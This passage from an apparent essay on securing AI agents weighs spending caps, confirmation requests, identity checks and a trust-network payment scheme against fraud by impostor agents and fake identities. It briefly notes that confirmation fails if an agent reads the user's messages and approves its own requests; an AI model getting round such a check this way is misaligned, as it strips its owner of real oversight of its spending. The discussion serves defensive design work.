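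Spending caps and confirmation requests also have weaknesses. A daily cap of $50 per account doesn't stop a thief with 1,000 stolen accounts from spending $50,000 a day. Confirmation is useless if the agent can read the user's messages and answer the request itself, and a user who gets twenty requests a day may approve them all without reading them. Frequent requests also use up much of the time the agent was meant to save.

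### Privileges that limits can't protect

Reyzelman (2026), in *Intent, Not Identity*, argues that identity systems for agents show who a visitor is but not whether to let it in. Yet a website often has to make that decision before the visitor has done anything except request a page. A newspaper that shows its articles to search crawlers has to decide whether to send the page when the request arrives, and it can't take the text back if the crawler turns out to be an impostor. It can send only a few pages at first, but it still has to rely on the visitor's name, address or signature to decide whether to send those.

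Cooperation between agents raises the same problem, though money is partly an exception. *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) proposes a network in which agents trust one another up to a limited amount of money. An agent can pay a stranger only through a chain of agents that trust one another, and each link must have enough unused trust to cover the payment. The system reserves that amount of trust until the payer reports on the service. A good report releases it, and a bad one uses it up.

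If honest agents have extended a total of $20 in trust to accounts that a fraudster controls, they never have more than $20 at risk at one time. The fraudster can create 10,000 more accounts that all vouch for one another, but every payment from an honest agent still has to pass through the original $20 of links. The limit held in tests with up to 10,000 fake identities.

Authorizing a common payment would cost between 4 and 21 cents. That is a lot when the median agent on Base had received only 70 cents in total payments, by Xiong and colleagues' estimate. The network also has to start from a group of agents that everyone trusts, so whoever chooses them has some of the power of a registry's owner.

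Other kinds of cooperation are harder to measure and limit. An agent can wait for its owner's approval before it deletes files for another agent, and it can keep backups. But if it tells an impostor the highest price its owner will pay, no later check can undo the disclosure.

Limits on actions do even less to protect credibility. A reader who takes a Moltbook post as evidence of what AI systems want has already given it credibility. The forum can label or delete the post once somebody has traced it to a human, but by then the reader may have repeated it to others. Without evidence about who chose the words, a reader can only give the post less weight.
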